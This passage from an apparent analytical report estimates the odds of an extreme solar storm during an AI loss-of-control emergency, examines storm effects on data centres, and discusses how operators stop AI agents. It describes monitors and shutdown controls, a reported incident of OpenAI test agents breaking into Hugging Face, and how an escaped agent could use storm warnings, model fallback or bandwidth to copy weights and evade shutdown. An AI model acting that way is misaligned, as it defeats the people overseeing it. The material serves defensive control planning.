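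The estimates also depend on the strength of the 1859 storm, which is uncertain. Love and colleagues (2024) extended a similar record and found an average wait of 1,003 years for a storm of 964 nT, but only 445 years for one of 866 nT. A single doubtful reading in Bombay therefore more than doubles the estimated wait. The choice of threshold matters even more if one takes the old value of 1,760 nT seriously. Yermolaev and colleagues expected a storm of that size about once in 500 years, or 2% a decade, while Moriña and colleagues put the chance at 0.0005%, which is 4,000 times lower.

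If the 1859 storm was weaker than people think, the risk today is higher. The telegraphs failed regardless of how the storm would have measured on the index, so a weaker and more frequent kind of storm would be enough to cause that much disruption.

A chance of a few per cent a decade seems most reasonable. The 12% figure depends on a fat tail that nobody has confirmed, and the estimates near 1% fit poorly with three great storms between 1859 and 1921. Storms like that of March 1989, which blacked out Quebec, are much more common. Love put the chance of a storm stronger than that one at 0.246 per solar cycle, or about 23% a decade.

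### Is there an upper limit?

A curve extended far enough will predict storms stronger than is physically possible. *Time scale of the largest imaginable magnetic storm* (Vasyliūnas, 2013) puts the ceiling at about 2,500 nT. The Earth's magnetic field holds in the particles that make up the ring current, and their outward pressure can't much exceed the pressure of the field, which limits how strong the current can grow. Other work in *Extreme solar events* puts the ceiling at about 2,000 nT. Both limits are high enough to allow another storm like the one in 1859, or one twice as strong.

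*A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) proposes a much lower ceiling of 851 nT. It fits the readings from 1957 to 2014 with a family of curves in which one parameter determines whether there is an upper limit, and the best fit has one. This would make the Carrington storm the worst possible case. But the strongest storm in those data reached only 589 nT, and the paper gives a wide range around its estimate. Both of Love and colleagues' estimates for the 1859 storm exceed the proposed limit.

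As the solar wind grows stronger, the disturbance it causes on Earth seems to level off, an effect called saturation. In July 2026 Nithin Sivadas of NASA and his colleagues argued in *Nature* that this is an illusion. *Geomagnetic storms could get worse than we thought* (Physics Today, 2026) explains that the main measurements come from a spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, and the wind changes on the way. When the spacecraft records an extreme value, the wind that reaches the Earth is usually less extreme, so the Earth's response appears weaker than expected. When the team corrected for this using spacecraft closer to the Earth, the levelling-off disappeared. One of the team works at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, whose Geophysical Institute says in *Extreme solar storms can hit Earth harder than thought* that disturbances in a major storm could be twice as strong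 as scientists have estimated.

A week earlier, Love, Rigler and colleagues (2026), in *Interplanetary electric fields for extreme magnetic storms*, had reached the opposite conclusion about saturation. They found that Dst rises less than proportionally with the electric field of the solar wind, and they confidently rejected a linear relationship. Both teams could be right, because Sivadas and his colleagues studied a different index, the polar cap index, which reflects activity near the poles. But Love, Rigler and colleagues also relied on solar-wind measurements, so the same kind of error could account for some of the saturation they found.

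In July 2012, a solar cloud crossed the Earth's orbit but missed the planet. One model put the storm it could have caused at 1,182 nT, stronger than the 1859 storm. Love, Rigler and colleagues put it at about 495 nT, with a range from 378 to 648, which is most likely weaker than the March 1989 storm. But they warn that, by the same relation, a Carrington-class storm needs a less exceptional solar wind than earlier work supposed, so the conditions for one may be more common.

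This affects estimates of how much stronger solar storms could be than those already on record. It does not change the measurements of the recorded storms, which were made by observatories on the ground.

### The chance of a storm in the month after a loss of control

Suppose that people lose control of an AI system and have 30 days before the harm becomes irreversible. If storms arrive at random and at a steady rate, and the chance per decade is *P*, then the chance of at least one storm in those 30 days is

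1 − (1 − *P*)^(30/3652)

because a decade has about 3,652 days. For 12% a decade this comes to about 1 in 950, and for 1% to about 1 in 12,000.

| Estimate for a Carrington-class storm | Chance per decade | Chance in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Riley, 2012 | 12% | 1 in 950 |
| Riley and Love, power law | 10.3% | 1 in 1,100 |
| Chapman and colleagues | 7% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Kataoka | 4–6% | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
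| Riley and Love, lognormal | 3.0% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Love and colleagues (2024), storm of 866 nT | 2.2% | 1 in 5,400 |
| Love and colleagues (2024), storm of 964 nT | 1.0% | 1 in 12,000 |
| Moriña and colleagues | 0.92% | 1 in 13,000 |

Even on the highest estimate, the chance of the storm arriving during the emergency is only 1 in 950. The chance rises in proportion to the length of the emergency. If the emergency lasted a year, the chance would be about 1 in 80 on the highest estimate and 1 in 1,000 on an estimate of 1% a decade. These are the chances that the storm arrives, whether or not it would stop the AI system.

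Storms tend to cluster rather than arrive at random, because a single active region on the Sun can throw off several clouds while it faces the Earth. Another storm struck on 29 August 1859, days before the great storm of that year, and Hapgood and colleagues expect a severe spell to last up to about two weeks. Clustering makes a second storm more likely after the first, but it is little help to someone waiting for the first.

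The solar cycle matters more. Solar activity rises and falls over about 11 years, and large storms are more common around the peak and in the years just after it. If four-fifths of extreme storms fell in the more active half of the cycle, the chance of one in a given month would be 1.6 times the average in that half and 0.4 times the average in the other. With an average chance of 12% a decade, that is about 1 in 600 for a month in the active half and 1 in 2,400 for a month in the quiet half. The latest peak came near the end of 2024, according to Physics Today, so October 2026 is about two years past it. The storms of October 2003 struck at a similar stage of their cycle.

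Solar activity also changes over periods longer than the 11-year cycle. It weakened from the 1980s, and in 2017 Riley and Love warned that their figures might be upper limits if the decline continued. However, NASA JPL's *NASA Analysis Shows Sun's Activity Ramping Up* (2025) describes a study by Jamie Jasinski and Marco Velli, who found that activity has been rising since 2008. The speed, density, temperature and magnetic field strength of the ordinary solar wind all increased, as AAS Nova's *Selections from 2025* (2025) summarises. This removes one reason to lower the estimates, but the study did not measure extreme storms, and Jasinski calls the longer trends much less predictable than the 11-year cycle. Even if the rise doubled the rate of Carrington-class storms, the best odds in the table would improve only to about 1 in 475.

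## What would an extreme solar storm do to AI data centres?

An extreme solar storm would affect data centres mainly through the power grid and would do little to their chips. The most likely result is a blackout across a large region for hours or days, which most data centres would get through on their generators. Engineers disagree about whether the storm would also leave some places without power for months by ruining transformers that take a year or more to replace.

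### How a storm gets into the grid

During a solar storm, currents of millions of amperes flow high in the atmosphere, mostly in the zones around the magnetic poles where auroras appear. As these currents strengthen and shift, they change the magnetic field at the ground, which creates an electric field there. This electric field is too weak to matter over a few metres, but the voltage it produces can add up along hundreds of kilometres of power line.

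A transmission line has a transformer at each end, and engineers connect both transformers to the ground for safety. The line, the transformers and the earth between them therefore form a loop. If a line of length *L* lies along an electric field *E*, and the loop has resistance *R*, the storm drives a geomagnetically induced current through it of

*I* = *EL*/*R*

Anna Kelbert, a geophysicist, told the energy-industry site Enlit that a field of 20 volts per kilometre along a typical 200-kilometre line in Maine would produce 4,000 volts. If the circuit had a resistance of five ohms, the current would be 800 amperes. This is a pessimistic estimate, because real fields change strength and direction along a line. Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024), in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, simulated the high-voltage grid of the contiguous United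 States and found that the highest voltage on any line in a once-in-250-years storm was about 1,100 volts.

An induced current takes between ten seconds and 15 minutes to complete a cycle, while the grid's own current completes 50 or 60 cycles every second, so the induced current is practically constant for a transformer. A transformer changes voltage using coils around a steel core. The grid's alternating current magnetises the core in one direction and then the other, and designers give the core only slightly more steel than these swings require. The nearly constant induced current shifts both swings in the same direction, so the core reaches the limit of the magnetism it can hold during one half of every cycle. Engineers call this half-cycle saturation.

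When a transformer's core saturates, its magnetic field leaks into the surrounding metal and heats it, and enough prolonged heat destroys the insulation. The transformer also draws a distorted current and much more reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains magnetic fields without delivering energy. If the grid runs short of reactive power, its voltage drops. The distorted current can also trip protective switches and disconnect healthy equipment, including the devices that supply reactive power. If the grid loses enough of these devices, its voltage collapses, causing a blackout.

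A storm can therefore black out a region without damaging its equipment, or damage transformers while the power stays on. The blackout may even protect the equipment. In comments to the US energy regulator, the South African engineer Trevor Gaunt (2020) pointed out that a grid collapse early in a storm spares transformers further damage. Where the grid holds, they can keep overheating for hours.

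### Why location matters

The currents overhead are strongest near the auroral zones, which expand towards the equator in a severe storm. A place's exposure depends more on its distance from the magnetic pole than on its distance from the geographic one. The magnetic pole lies on the American side of the Arctic, so New York is more exposed than Madrid, although both cities are at about the same latitude.

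The strength of the electric field also depends on the rock underneath. In ground that conducts well, the storm sets up currents whose magnetic field cancels much of the storm's magnetic change, so the electric field stays small. Hard old rock conducts poorly and lets a larger field build up. Love, Bedrosian and colleagues (2026), in *Magnetic storms and geoelectric hazards*, mapped the storm of March 1989 across the United States and found that power systems had trouble where the ground conducted poorly and when the electric field was intense. Most of these places were in the East and Midwest. Enlit reports that the field reached 22.79 volts per kilometre at one site in Maine, and Kelbert believes that the power industry regards anything above one as a threat.

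Utilities usually design grids to withstand the loss of any one component, on the assumption that birds, lightning and fires strike one place at a time. A solar storm loads hundreds of transformers at once, so many could fail from the same cause. Gaunt (2014) concludes in *Reducing uncertainty* that the usual planning rule is unsuitable for solar storms.

### Why the chips survive

A field of 20 volts per kilometre is only 0.02 volts per metre. Along a 300-metre building this adds up to six volts, and across a chip three centimetres wide to 0.0006 volts, far below the roughly one volt on which the chip runs. The current in the power lines hardly reaches the servers either, because a transformer passes on alternating current and blocks a steady one. (A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere differs in this respect, since it also produces a pulse fast enough to drive currents through short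 wires.)

Solar storms can burn equipment connected directly to a long conductor. The storm of May 1921 caused a fire at the telegraph and telephone station in Karlstad, Sweden (Lanabere, 2026). The wires into that station were metal, but data now travels to and from data centres mostly as light in glass fibre, which carries no current.

Particles from the Sun can cause errors in computer memory. When fast protons hit the atmosphere, they release neutrons, and a neutron that strikes a memory cell can turn a one into a zero. But the air above a data centre shields it about as well as ten metres of water would, and server memory stores extra bits that let it correct most single-bit errors. A strong particle storm might still crash some machines, in which case a training run would have to return to its last checkpoint more often than usual for some hours.

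### Quebec, Sweden and South Africa

The best-documented grid collapse caused by a solar storm came at 2:45 a.m. on 13 March 1989. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Power Failure in Canada During 1989* reproduces the account given by the utility, Hydro-Québec. The storm tripped several static compensators, which steady the voltage by supplying reactive power. The voltage began to swing, then the five lines from the James Bay power stations disconnected. They had been carrying 9,450 megawatts when the province was using 21,350. The rest of the grid failed within seconds.

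More than six million people lost power. Restoring it took over nine hours, partly because the blackout had disabled essential equipment. By noon the whole transmission system was working again, but 17% of customers still had no power because local networks had failed under the demand of a cold Monday morning. Oughton and colleagues cite an estimate of $6.5 million for the damaged equipment, which is small for a grid of that size.

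Later in the same storm, the auroral zone spread further south. According to a presentation to the US National Academies, this was when the storm damaged a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. New Jersey lost a large transformer without losing power, whereas most of Quebec's equipment survived its blackout. That fits Gaunt's argument, although two places are a small sample.

The storms of October 2003 blacked out about 50,000 customers in southern Sweden for an hour, according to *Geomagnetic storm of 29-31 October 2003* (Pulkkinen, Lindahl and colleagues, 2005). An analysis of Swedish power disturbances from STCE, a Belgian research centre, reports that the blackout did no permanent damage to transformers.

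In South Africa, the power stayed on and the damage appeared later. Gaunt studied the gases that build up in transformer oil as insulation breaks down. In seven large transformers, gas levels began to rise around the time of the storm, and all seven failed within a year. (Davis, writing for the Uptime Institute, puts the number at more than a dozen.) The South African space agency, SANSA, reports that a copper conductor at one power station melted within weeks and a 665-megawatt generator went out of service.

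Other engineers blamed these failures on other causes, and timing alone can't show who is right. Still, seven rises that began within the same few days are hard to explain by ordinary wear, and most of the transformers were only about halfway through their expected lives. If Gaunt is right, a country's grid can survive the storm intact and still lose power stations over the following months.

### The storms of 2024

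After the storms of May and October 2024, the Uptime Institute interviewed data-centre operators and searched press reports but found no signs of trouble. Davis thinks many operators would not have noticed the storms without the forecasts and the auroras. She credits the grid companies' preparations, the operators' backup power and a good deal of luck.

That is reassuring about storms of that size, but the May storm was probably less than half as strong as the one in 1859. A stronger storm could affect a data centre even without a blackout, because saturated transformers distort the power supply. If the distortion exceeds what the site's uninterruptible power supply can filter out, the site has to switch to its generators. If many large data centres switched at once, the grid would suddenly lose a large part of its load while its voltage was already unstable.

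Power demand from AI training can swing by hundreds of megawatts in an instant. In the SpaceNews article *How Space Weather Could Bust The AI Boom*, Scott McIntosh, a former deputy director of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, argues that the resulting risk of cascading outages is much greater during a severe solar storm. This is plausible, but nobody has yet seen it happen during such a storm.

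### Hours or years?

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, takes the more optimistic side in the dispute over how long a blackout would last. Its *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report* (2012) concludes that the most likely worst case is a voltage collapse like Quebec's, from which a grid recovers in hours to days. It rejects the claim that a severe storm would destroy large numbers of transformers, and predicts damage mainly in older units of certain designs and in those near the end of their lives. The South African transformers are an exception, because they were damaged halfway through their lives.

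On the other side, Peter Vincent Pry, who directed a task force on homeland security, testified in April 2012 that studies had reached a consensus on widespread transformer damage and a blackout lasting months or years, as Power Magazine reported. There was no such consensus. NERC had just published the opposite view, and PNNL, a US national laboratory, describes disagreement among scientists and engineers about how likely a catastrophe is. McIntosh argues more carefully that replacing transformers can take months or years, especially if they fail in several regions at once, which he writes that experts find plausible in a Carrington-class storm.

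Love, Bedrosian and colleagues warn in their review that a superstorm could widely disrupt power transmission. Such disruptions could last from a few seconds to days or weeks in the worst case, according to an article from the US Geological Survey, where Love works.

Two estimates of lasting damage are lower than the more alarming predictions. The final version of the study by Oughton and colleagues, which Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, summarised in September 2026, estimates that a once-in-a-century storm would cut power to 3.5 million Americans and a once-in-250-years storm to up to 5 million, or about 1.5% of the population. The larger storm would cost $1.81 billion a day. The USGS's *The Solar Cycle, Geology, and Geoelectric Hazards for Power Grids* cites older estimates of $0.6 to $2.6 trillion for a Carrington-class storm. At $1.81 billion a day, losses would take between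 11 months and nearly four years to reach those totals, so the older estimates must assume a far larger blackout, a very long one, or both.

Oughton and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they leave out voltage collapse and cascading failures. This is a large omission, since voltage collapse blacked out Quebec. Other assumptions raise the estimate. The model assumes that every place experiences its worst field at the same moment, which would not happen in a real storm. It also counts a substation as failed if a protective switch trips by mistake, a fault that staff might fix within hours. When the team compared the simulated currents with measurements from Tennessee in May 2024, the correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.70 across sites. The model is therefore more useful for finding vulnerable regions, such as the Upper Midwest and the coastal Northeast, than for predicting what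 will happen to a particular transformer.

In *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*, Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger (2024) estimate that a once-in-10,000-years storm would leave about 1% of people in Europe and North America without power for months to years. They assume that a region can cope until more than a third of its transformers overheat, because utilities often keep one spare for every three single-phase units. The weakest part is the extrapolation from 37 years of magnetic readings at one observatory in California to a 10,000-year storm on two continents.

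Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the number of people who would lose power with the number who would lose it for a long time. A voltage collapse could cut off tens of millions of people on the first night, but nearly all of them would have power again within days. Far fewer people would depend on transformers that the storm had destroyed, and they could wait much longer. Davis puts normal delivery times at 12 to 18 months, and the few manufacturers could not keep up if many utilities ordered at once. The most reasonable expectation seems to be a wide blackout that ends within days, with some areas dark for months. A year-long blackout across a continent would require far more transformer failures than any recorded storm has caused, but nobody can rule it out because the grid has never been through a storm like the one in 1859.

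### Submarine cables, satellites and clocks

A storm might also disconnect data centres from one another by damaging submarine cables. The glass fibres in these cables are immune, but the cables also contain repeaters, which amplify the light as it fades, and a metal conductor thousands of kilometres long that carries power to them from the shore. In 2021 the computer scientist Sangeetha Abdu Jyothi argued that currents induced by a storm could damage the repeaters, particularly on long cables at high latitudes, such as those across the North Atlantic. If several cables failed, repairs could take months because there are few repair ships.

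Engineers at Google later measured the supply voltage on four transoceanic cables during periods of high solar activity. The voltage rose and fell with the magnetic disturbance, and they extrapolated that in a storm like that of 1859 the change would stay within what the equipment could tolerate. Google owns cables, so it has an interest in the result, and the extrapolation goes well beyond the storms its engineers observed. Still, measurements from working cables are better evidence than an argument about what might happen. Even if Jyothi is right, broken cables would cut off AI systems on different continents from one another but would not stop any of them.

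Satellites are much more exposed. Los Alamos National Laboratory warns that a single severe storm could cripple a huge share of the roughly 15,000 in orbit. Particles damage their electronics, and the storm heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows satellites in low orbits. The Space Review's *Space weather and spaceflight* reports that this kind of drag shortened the lives of a series of Capella Space radar satellites.

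An AI data centre loses little directly when satellites fail, since it sends nearly all its data through fibre. It may use time signals from navigation satellites to synchronise its machines, but large operators usually have precise clocks of their own that can keep time during an outage. Losing the satellite signals could do more harm to the power grid. Gaunt notes that protective equipment that relies on GPS may malfunction in a severe storm, when grid operators need it most.

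### Data centres in orbit

Several space companies plan to launch large constellations of AI data centres, according to Eco-Business' *Race to deploy AI data centres in space raises safety concerns* (2026). These data centres would run on solar panels, so a blackout on the ground would not cut their power. But the storm would be more dangerous to them than to any data centre on Earth, because they would have no atmosphere overhead to absorb particles. An orbit that keeps the panels in constant sunlight also passes near the poles, where the Earth's magnetic field lets in the most particles.

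Satellites could also hit each other. Researchers calculate that if every satellite in low orbit suddenly lost the ability to manoeuvre, which a massive storm might cause, a catastrophic collision would probably follow in just under four days. Debris from one collision can cause more, so the damage could continue long after the storm had passed.

If operators lose control of a system on the ground, someone can still walk into the building and open a breaker. Operators can stop a system in orbit only by radio, which requires a ground station with power and a working antenna, and a satellite computer that still carries out commands. A storm that blacked out the ground stations but spared some of the satellites would therefore leave those satellites computing, and nobody could shut them down.

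### What a warning allows

Astronomers can see a magnetised cloud leave the Sun, and NERC says it takes 14 to 96 hours to reach the Earth. They cannot reliably predict which way its magnetic field will point, and therefore whether the storm will be severe. Spacecraft can measure the field's direction only when the cloud reaches them, about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth. A cloud travelling at 1,000 kilometres per second covers the remaining distance in 25 minutes, and one at 2,000 kilometres per second takes half that time. Gaunt says grid controllers would prefer about six hours' warning.

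Solar storm forecasts are improving slowly. In 2025 the US weather agency NOAA launched SOLAR-1, the first satellite built specifically to monitor space weather continuously. NASA describes an AI model that uses solar wind measurements to give 30 minutes' warning of where on Earth a storm will strike.

Even a short warning helps if staff have a plan ready. New Zealand's grid company, Transpower, trained its control room to reconfigure the network during a storm. It first used the plan in May 2024, and nobody lost power. *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 Gannon G5* (Mac Manus, 2025) reports that the current at a transformer in Dunedin peaked at about 113 amperes, compared with about 200 in a simulation without the plan.

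With a day's notice, data-centre operators can test their generators, fill their tanks and arrange deliveries. AI developers can save checkpoints and send copies of their weights to places where the storm is unlikely to cause blackouts. A ten-gigabit connection could transfer a one-terabyte copy within the final 20-minute warning, or about 60 terabytes in 14 hours. The forecasts are public, so an AI agent that had escaped its operators' control could use the warning in the same way if it had access to the weights and to computers elsewhere.

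### After a day, a week and a month

Once the grid has failed, most sites can run only as long as they have diesel. A generator produces roughly four kilowatt-hours per litre, so a data centre drawing 100 megawatts burns about 600,000 litres a day, or 20 road tankers of 30,000 litres each. A one-gigawatt site would need 200 tankers a day while hospitals and water companies in the region were also asking for fuel. Companies would probably pause training first, because they can resume it from a checkpoint, and save the diesel for services customers were using.

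No extreme storm has struck since data centres existed, so the timetable below is an inference from the evidence on grids and fuel.

| Site | After a day | After a week | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid stayed up | Running | Running | Running, unless a weakened transformer fails |
| The grid collapsed without lasting damage | Mostly running, on generators or restored power | Running on grid power | Running |
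| The storm destroyed local transformers; diesel backup only | Mostly running, at reduced load | Running only with regular deliveries | Mostly off |
| The site generates its own power from piped gas | Running | Running while gas arrives | Running while gas and spare parts arrive |
| In orbit | Some running, some damaged | Fewer running if collisions begin | Unknown |

A storm would shut down only the sites in the third row, which would be a minority even in the worst-hit countries. Data centres in Singapore or southern India, far from the auroral zones, would probably not lose grid power. A company with copies of a model in Virginia and Singapore might have too few chips to serve all its customers for some weeks, but the model would keep running.

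## Can the company running an AI system switch it off?

The company that runs a model can send a stop command to every region at once, whereas a solar storm would leave the model running wherever the power stayed on. On the company's own machines, the command usually takes effect within seconds or minutes. Noticing a problem can take far longer, and stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done.

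Several companies often run an AI system together. A retailer might run an agent on servers rented from a cloud provider, and the agent might send requests to a model that a developer runs in another provider's data center. The retailer can stop the agent's program, the developer can refuse its requests, and the owner of either data center can cut the power there, but none of them can do all of this alone.

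On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice for organisations that run AI agents, after several incidents in which AI models had acted outside their instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency wants every organisation to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The agency warns that ending the agent's program may not be enough, and that staff may also have to restrict its network access and cut its connection to the model.

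### From one password to a whole site

Staff need more information to use a narrower control. They can cut the power if they know only which building an agent is running in, but to revoke its passwords they need to know which agent is misbehaving and which passwords it holds.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and login sessions that let an agent use other systems. If staff revoke them, the agent keeps running, but its requests to the bank, mailbox or database fail. How soon they fail depends on the type of credential. Some services look up every credential in a central list, so a revoked one stops working at the next request. Others accept a signed token without checking with the issuer, so a revoked token can keep working until the expiry time written into it, perhaps an hour later.

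The NCSC therefore recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular also recommends this, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". Unless a person renews the credential, the agent loses access when it expires, even if nobody has noticed a problem. This advantage disappears if the harness can renew the credential automatically.

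Each agent needs its own identity. If it logs in with an employee's account, revoking that account also locks out the employee, and no one can tell from the logs which of them did what. The NCSC also suggests a proxy, a program that adds the password to each outgoing request. The agent never receives the password, so it cannot copy the password to another machine.

Ending the job stops the harness itself. An operating system can kill a program in under a second, but the software that manages large clusters of servers typically gives a program about half a minute to close its files first. This software also restarts programs that crash, so staff have to set it not to restart the agent.

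Developers can automate this kind of stop for a single conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can halt the conversation when it finds a possible problem. The agent does not wait for the review before taking its next step, so a harmful action may be complete before the conversation is halted. OpenAI warns that the service can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

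Anything the agent has handed to other systems continues after the agent is stopped. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so staff have to find out whether it is pending or complete and whether anyone can still stop it. Customer records that the agent changed stay changed. A program it installed on another machine, or a task it scheduled, is ordinary software and can run without the model.

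A developer can also stop inference. It can block one customer's account, withdraw a model from all customers, or shut down every copy, including those its own staff use. Blocking an account takes seconds. Withdrawing a model everywhere should take minutes if all the copies get their settings from one place. A single change can affect many regions at once, as the platform fault that disrupted GPT-5.2 in seven Azure regions showed. But Microsoft, not OpenAI, owned that platform. Developers that sell their models through other companies' clouds may need those companies' help to stop every copy, and they have no control over copies that others run independently.

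Cutting network connections can be very fast, and it stops an agent from affecting the outside world even if staff do not know which program is responsible. In October 2021, a single mistaken command during maintenance cut the links between Facebook's data centres, and the company's services disappeared from the internet for about six hours. The engineers' repair tools relied on the same network, so the company had to send people to the data centres. A company that plans to isolate its network in an emergency needs a separate way for staff to reach its systems.

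How easily a company can cut off an AI agent depends largely on how it has set up its network. The NCSC advises organisations to keep the machines that run agents separate from those that run models, where possible, which gives staff an obvious link to cut. It also advises them to block all connections except those on an approved list, so that staff have only a short list to close. The agency ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to a setup in which the model runs locally and the agent has no outside connection.

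Programs on an isolated network keep running and can still damage whatever they can reach inside it. But isolation preserves the contents of the machines' memory, which a power cut would erase and which may help investigators.

Many data halls have an emergency power-off button, mainly for fires, that disconnects the servers from both the grid and the batteries. It stops every program in the hall at once. Without such a button, staff have to open the breakers between the batteries and the servers, because disconnecting the grid would only start the generators. Copies of the AI system in other buildings keep running. Restarting the hall can take hours, as it did after Google's power failure in London.

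Pressing the button also stops the work of every other customer in the hall. A developer that rents its servers usually cannot press it and has to ask the building's owner. Michael Vermeer of RAND told USA Today that even a company with full control might hesitate, because shutting down a data centre exposes it to legal claims and angry customers. If the company is not liable for the harm it fails to prevent, he said, using the switch might never be rational.

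### When the harness switches to another model

Thinh Nguyen, the law professor who compared models to actors, told USA Today that a harness could find several replacements for a model. If he lost his connection to OpenAI, he could switch to Anthropic, then to a private cloud model from Amazon, Google or xAI, and finally to a Chinese model. He concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch works.

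Switching to another model is technically easy, and companies have good reason to prepare for it because it keeps them working when one provider has an outage. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises businesses to avoid depending on a single provider and to look for alternative models. If a company builds its harness to switch models automatically after an error, an emergency stop at one developer will trigger the same switch.

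But besides an internet connection, a harness needs an account with the second company, a valid key and a way to pay. Its network must also let it reach the second company's servers. An approved list of the kind the NCSC recommends would block the connection unless someone had added that address. Above all, the harness needs a machine to run on. If that machine belongs to the operator, the operator can end the program, however many other models are on the market.

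Nguyen's conclusion is therefore too strong for an ordinary agent in a company's own cloud account. It is closer to the truth for a harness that runs on unidentified machines and either has its own accounts with several providers or uses an open-weight model on those machines. Researchers have also begun to test whether outsiders, such as the owner of a website that an agent visits, can halt someone else's agent.

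Whether the harm continues under a new model also depends on its cause. If a person set up the harness to commit fraud, the next model will receive the same instructions and may well follow them. If the harm came from a tendency in the first model's weights, such as cheating on difficult tasks, a different model may not share it, and might refuse the task or do it honestly. But the new model would still read the old model's notes, and a plan written there could lead it to continue the misbehaviour.

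For an agent on known machines, the safest course is to stop the harness and revoke its keys for every provider at the same time. Cutting off only the model lets the harness look for another while staff are still working out what happened.

### How long it takes to notice

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

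| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent doing things that its test did not allow |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that agents had caused; testing later resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping test runs |
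| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI began stopping runs on the day of the alert, but that was eight days after the break-in began. By then Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own systems, two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. The agents had meanwhile remained active inside OpenAI's network. An earlier alert could have let OpenAI stop them more than a week sooner, whereas a faster switch would have gained hours at most.

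Signs of the problem had appeared in late May, but OpenAI took more than seven weeks to recognise it. The managers who handled the July outage did not know how significant the other team's observations were, so they fixed the immediate fault and let testing resume. By 8 July the agents were again doing things the tests did not allow. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

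OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company reached that conclusion after the incident, when it had already used the investigation to improve its monitors. A different kind of incident might be harder to catch. OpenAI also had monitors of this kind before July but was not running them on these tests.

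OpenAI has since set itself the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This is a sensible default, because staff who are still unsure by then pause the activity instead of letting it continue. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers.

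If both steps take the full time allowed, an agent has an hour to act. A connection of ten gigabits per second can carry 4.5 terabytes in that time, which is more than the weights of Kimi K3 take up at one byte per parameter. So a pause after an hour could have limited an intrusion that lasted days, but it might come too late to prevent the theft of a model. A cap on outgoing data would leave more time to intervene. At 100 megabits per second, for example, sending a single terabyte takes about 22 hours.

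OpenAI eventually aims to have severe problems trigger a fully autonomous shutdown, which would remove the half hour staff are given to check an alert. False alarms make this difficult. If a monitor checked a million harmless runs a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would stop ten of them every day. A company could easily tolerate this if each alarm paused one run, but not if each alarm cut the power to a building. Automatic shutdown is therefore best suited to narrow controls that staff can quickly reverse, while decisions about wider ones are better left to people.

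Those people need to know in advance that the decision is theirs. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT gets to switch off the AI when a business uses it inside software it bought. Earlier NCSC guidance, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, tells organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent. The August advice suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are watching.

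Even good monitoring catches misbehaviour only after it has begun. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said after the summer's incidents that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". Limits on what an agent can reach, such as approved lists and short-lived credentials, work even before anyone notices a problem.

### The chance that the switch itself fails

A shutdown control is rarely used, so a fault in it can stay hidden until someone needs it. Engineers call this risk the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety device does not work when it is needed.

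Suppose that hidden faults arise at a rate λ and that staff test the control at intervals of *T*, repairing any fault they find. A fault is equally likely to arise at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore approximately

λ*T*/2

If one hidden fault arises every ten years on average, λ is 0.1 per year. The results for different test intervals are as follows.

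| Time between tests | Average chance that the control fails when needed |
|---|---|
| Ten years | 37% |
| One year | 5% |
| One month | 0.4% |
| One week | 0.1% |

(For ten years the simple formula would give 50%, because it counts new faults in a control that is already broken. The table uses the exact value.)

One fault in ten years may be a realistic rate for a mechanical breaker, but it is optimistic for software that engineers change every week. An update might move the agents to a new cluster that the stop command does not cover. If such a fault arises once a year, a stop command tested monthly has a 4% chance of failing when it is needed, about the same as the more reliable control tested yearly.

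The calculation also assumes that each test finds every fault. Suppose that monthly tests cannot reveal one fault in ten, and that these faults stay hidden for ten years. They would raise the total from 0.4% to about 5.4%. Google's generator controllers in London had a fault that an ordinary generator test would probably not have revealed.

A second control helps if it can fail independently of the first. If two controls each have a 5% chance of failure and staff test them together once a year, both would fail about 0.3% of the time. If one fault in ten disables both, the figure rises to about 0.8%. A shared login system could easily cause such a fault. If staff need it to revoke credentials, stop inference and change network settings, they lose all three controls when it goes down or an agent takes it over, though they could still use a power-off button on the wall.

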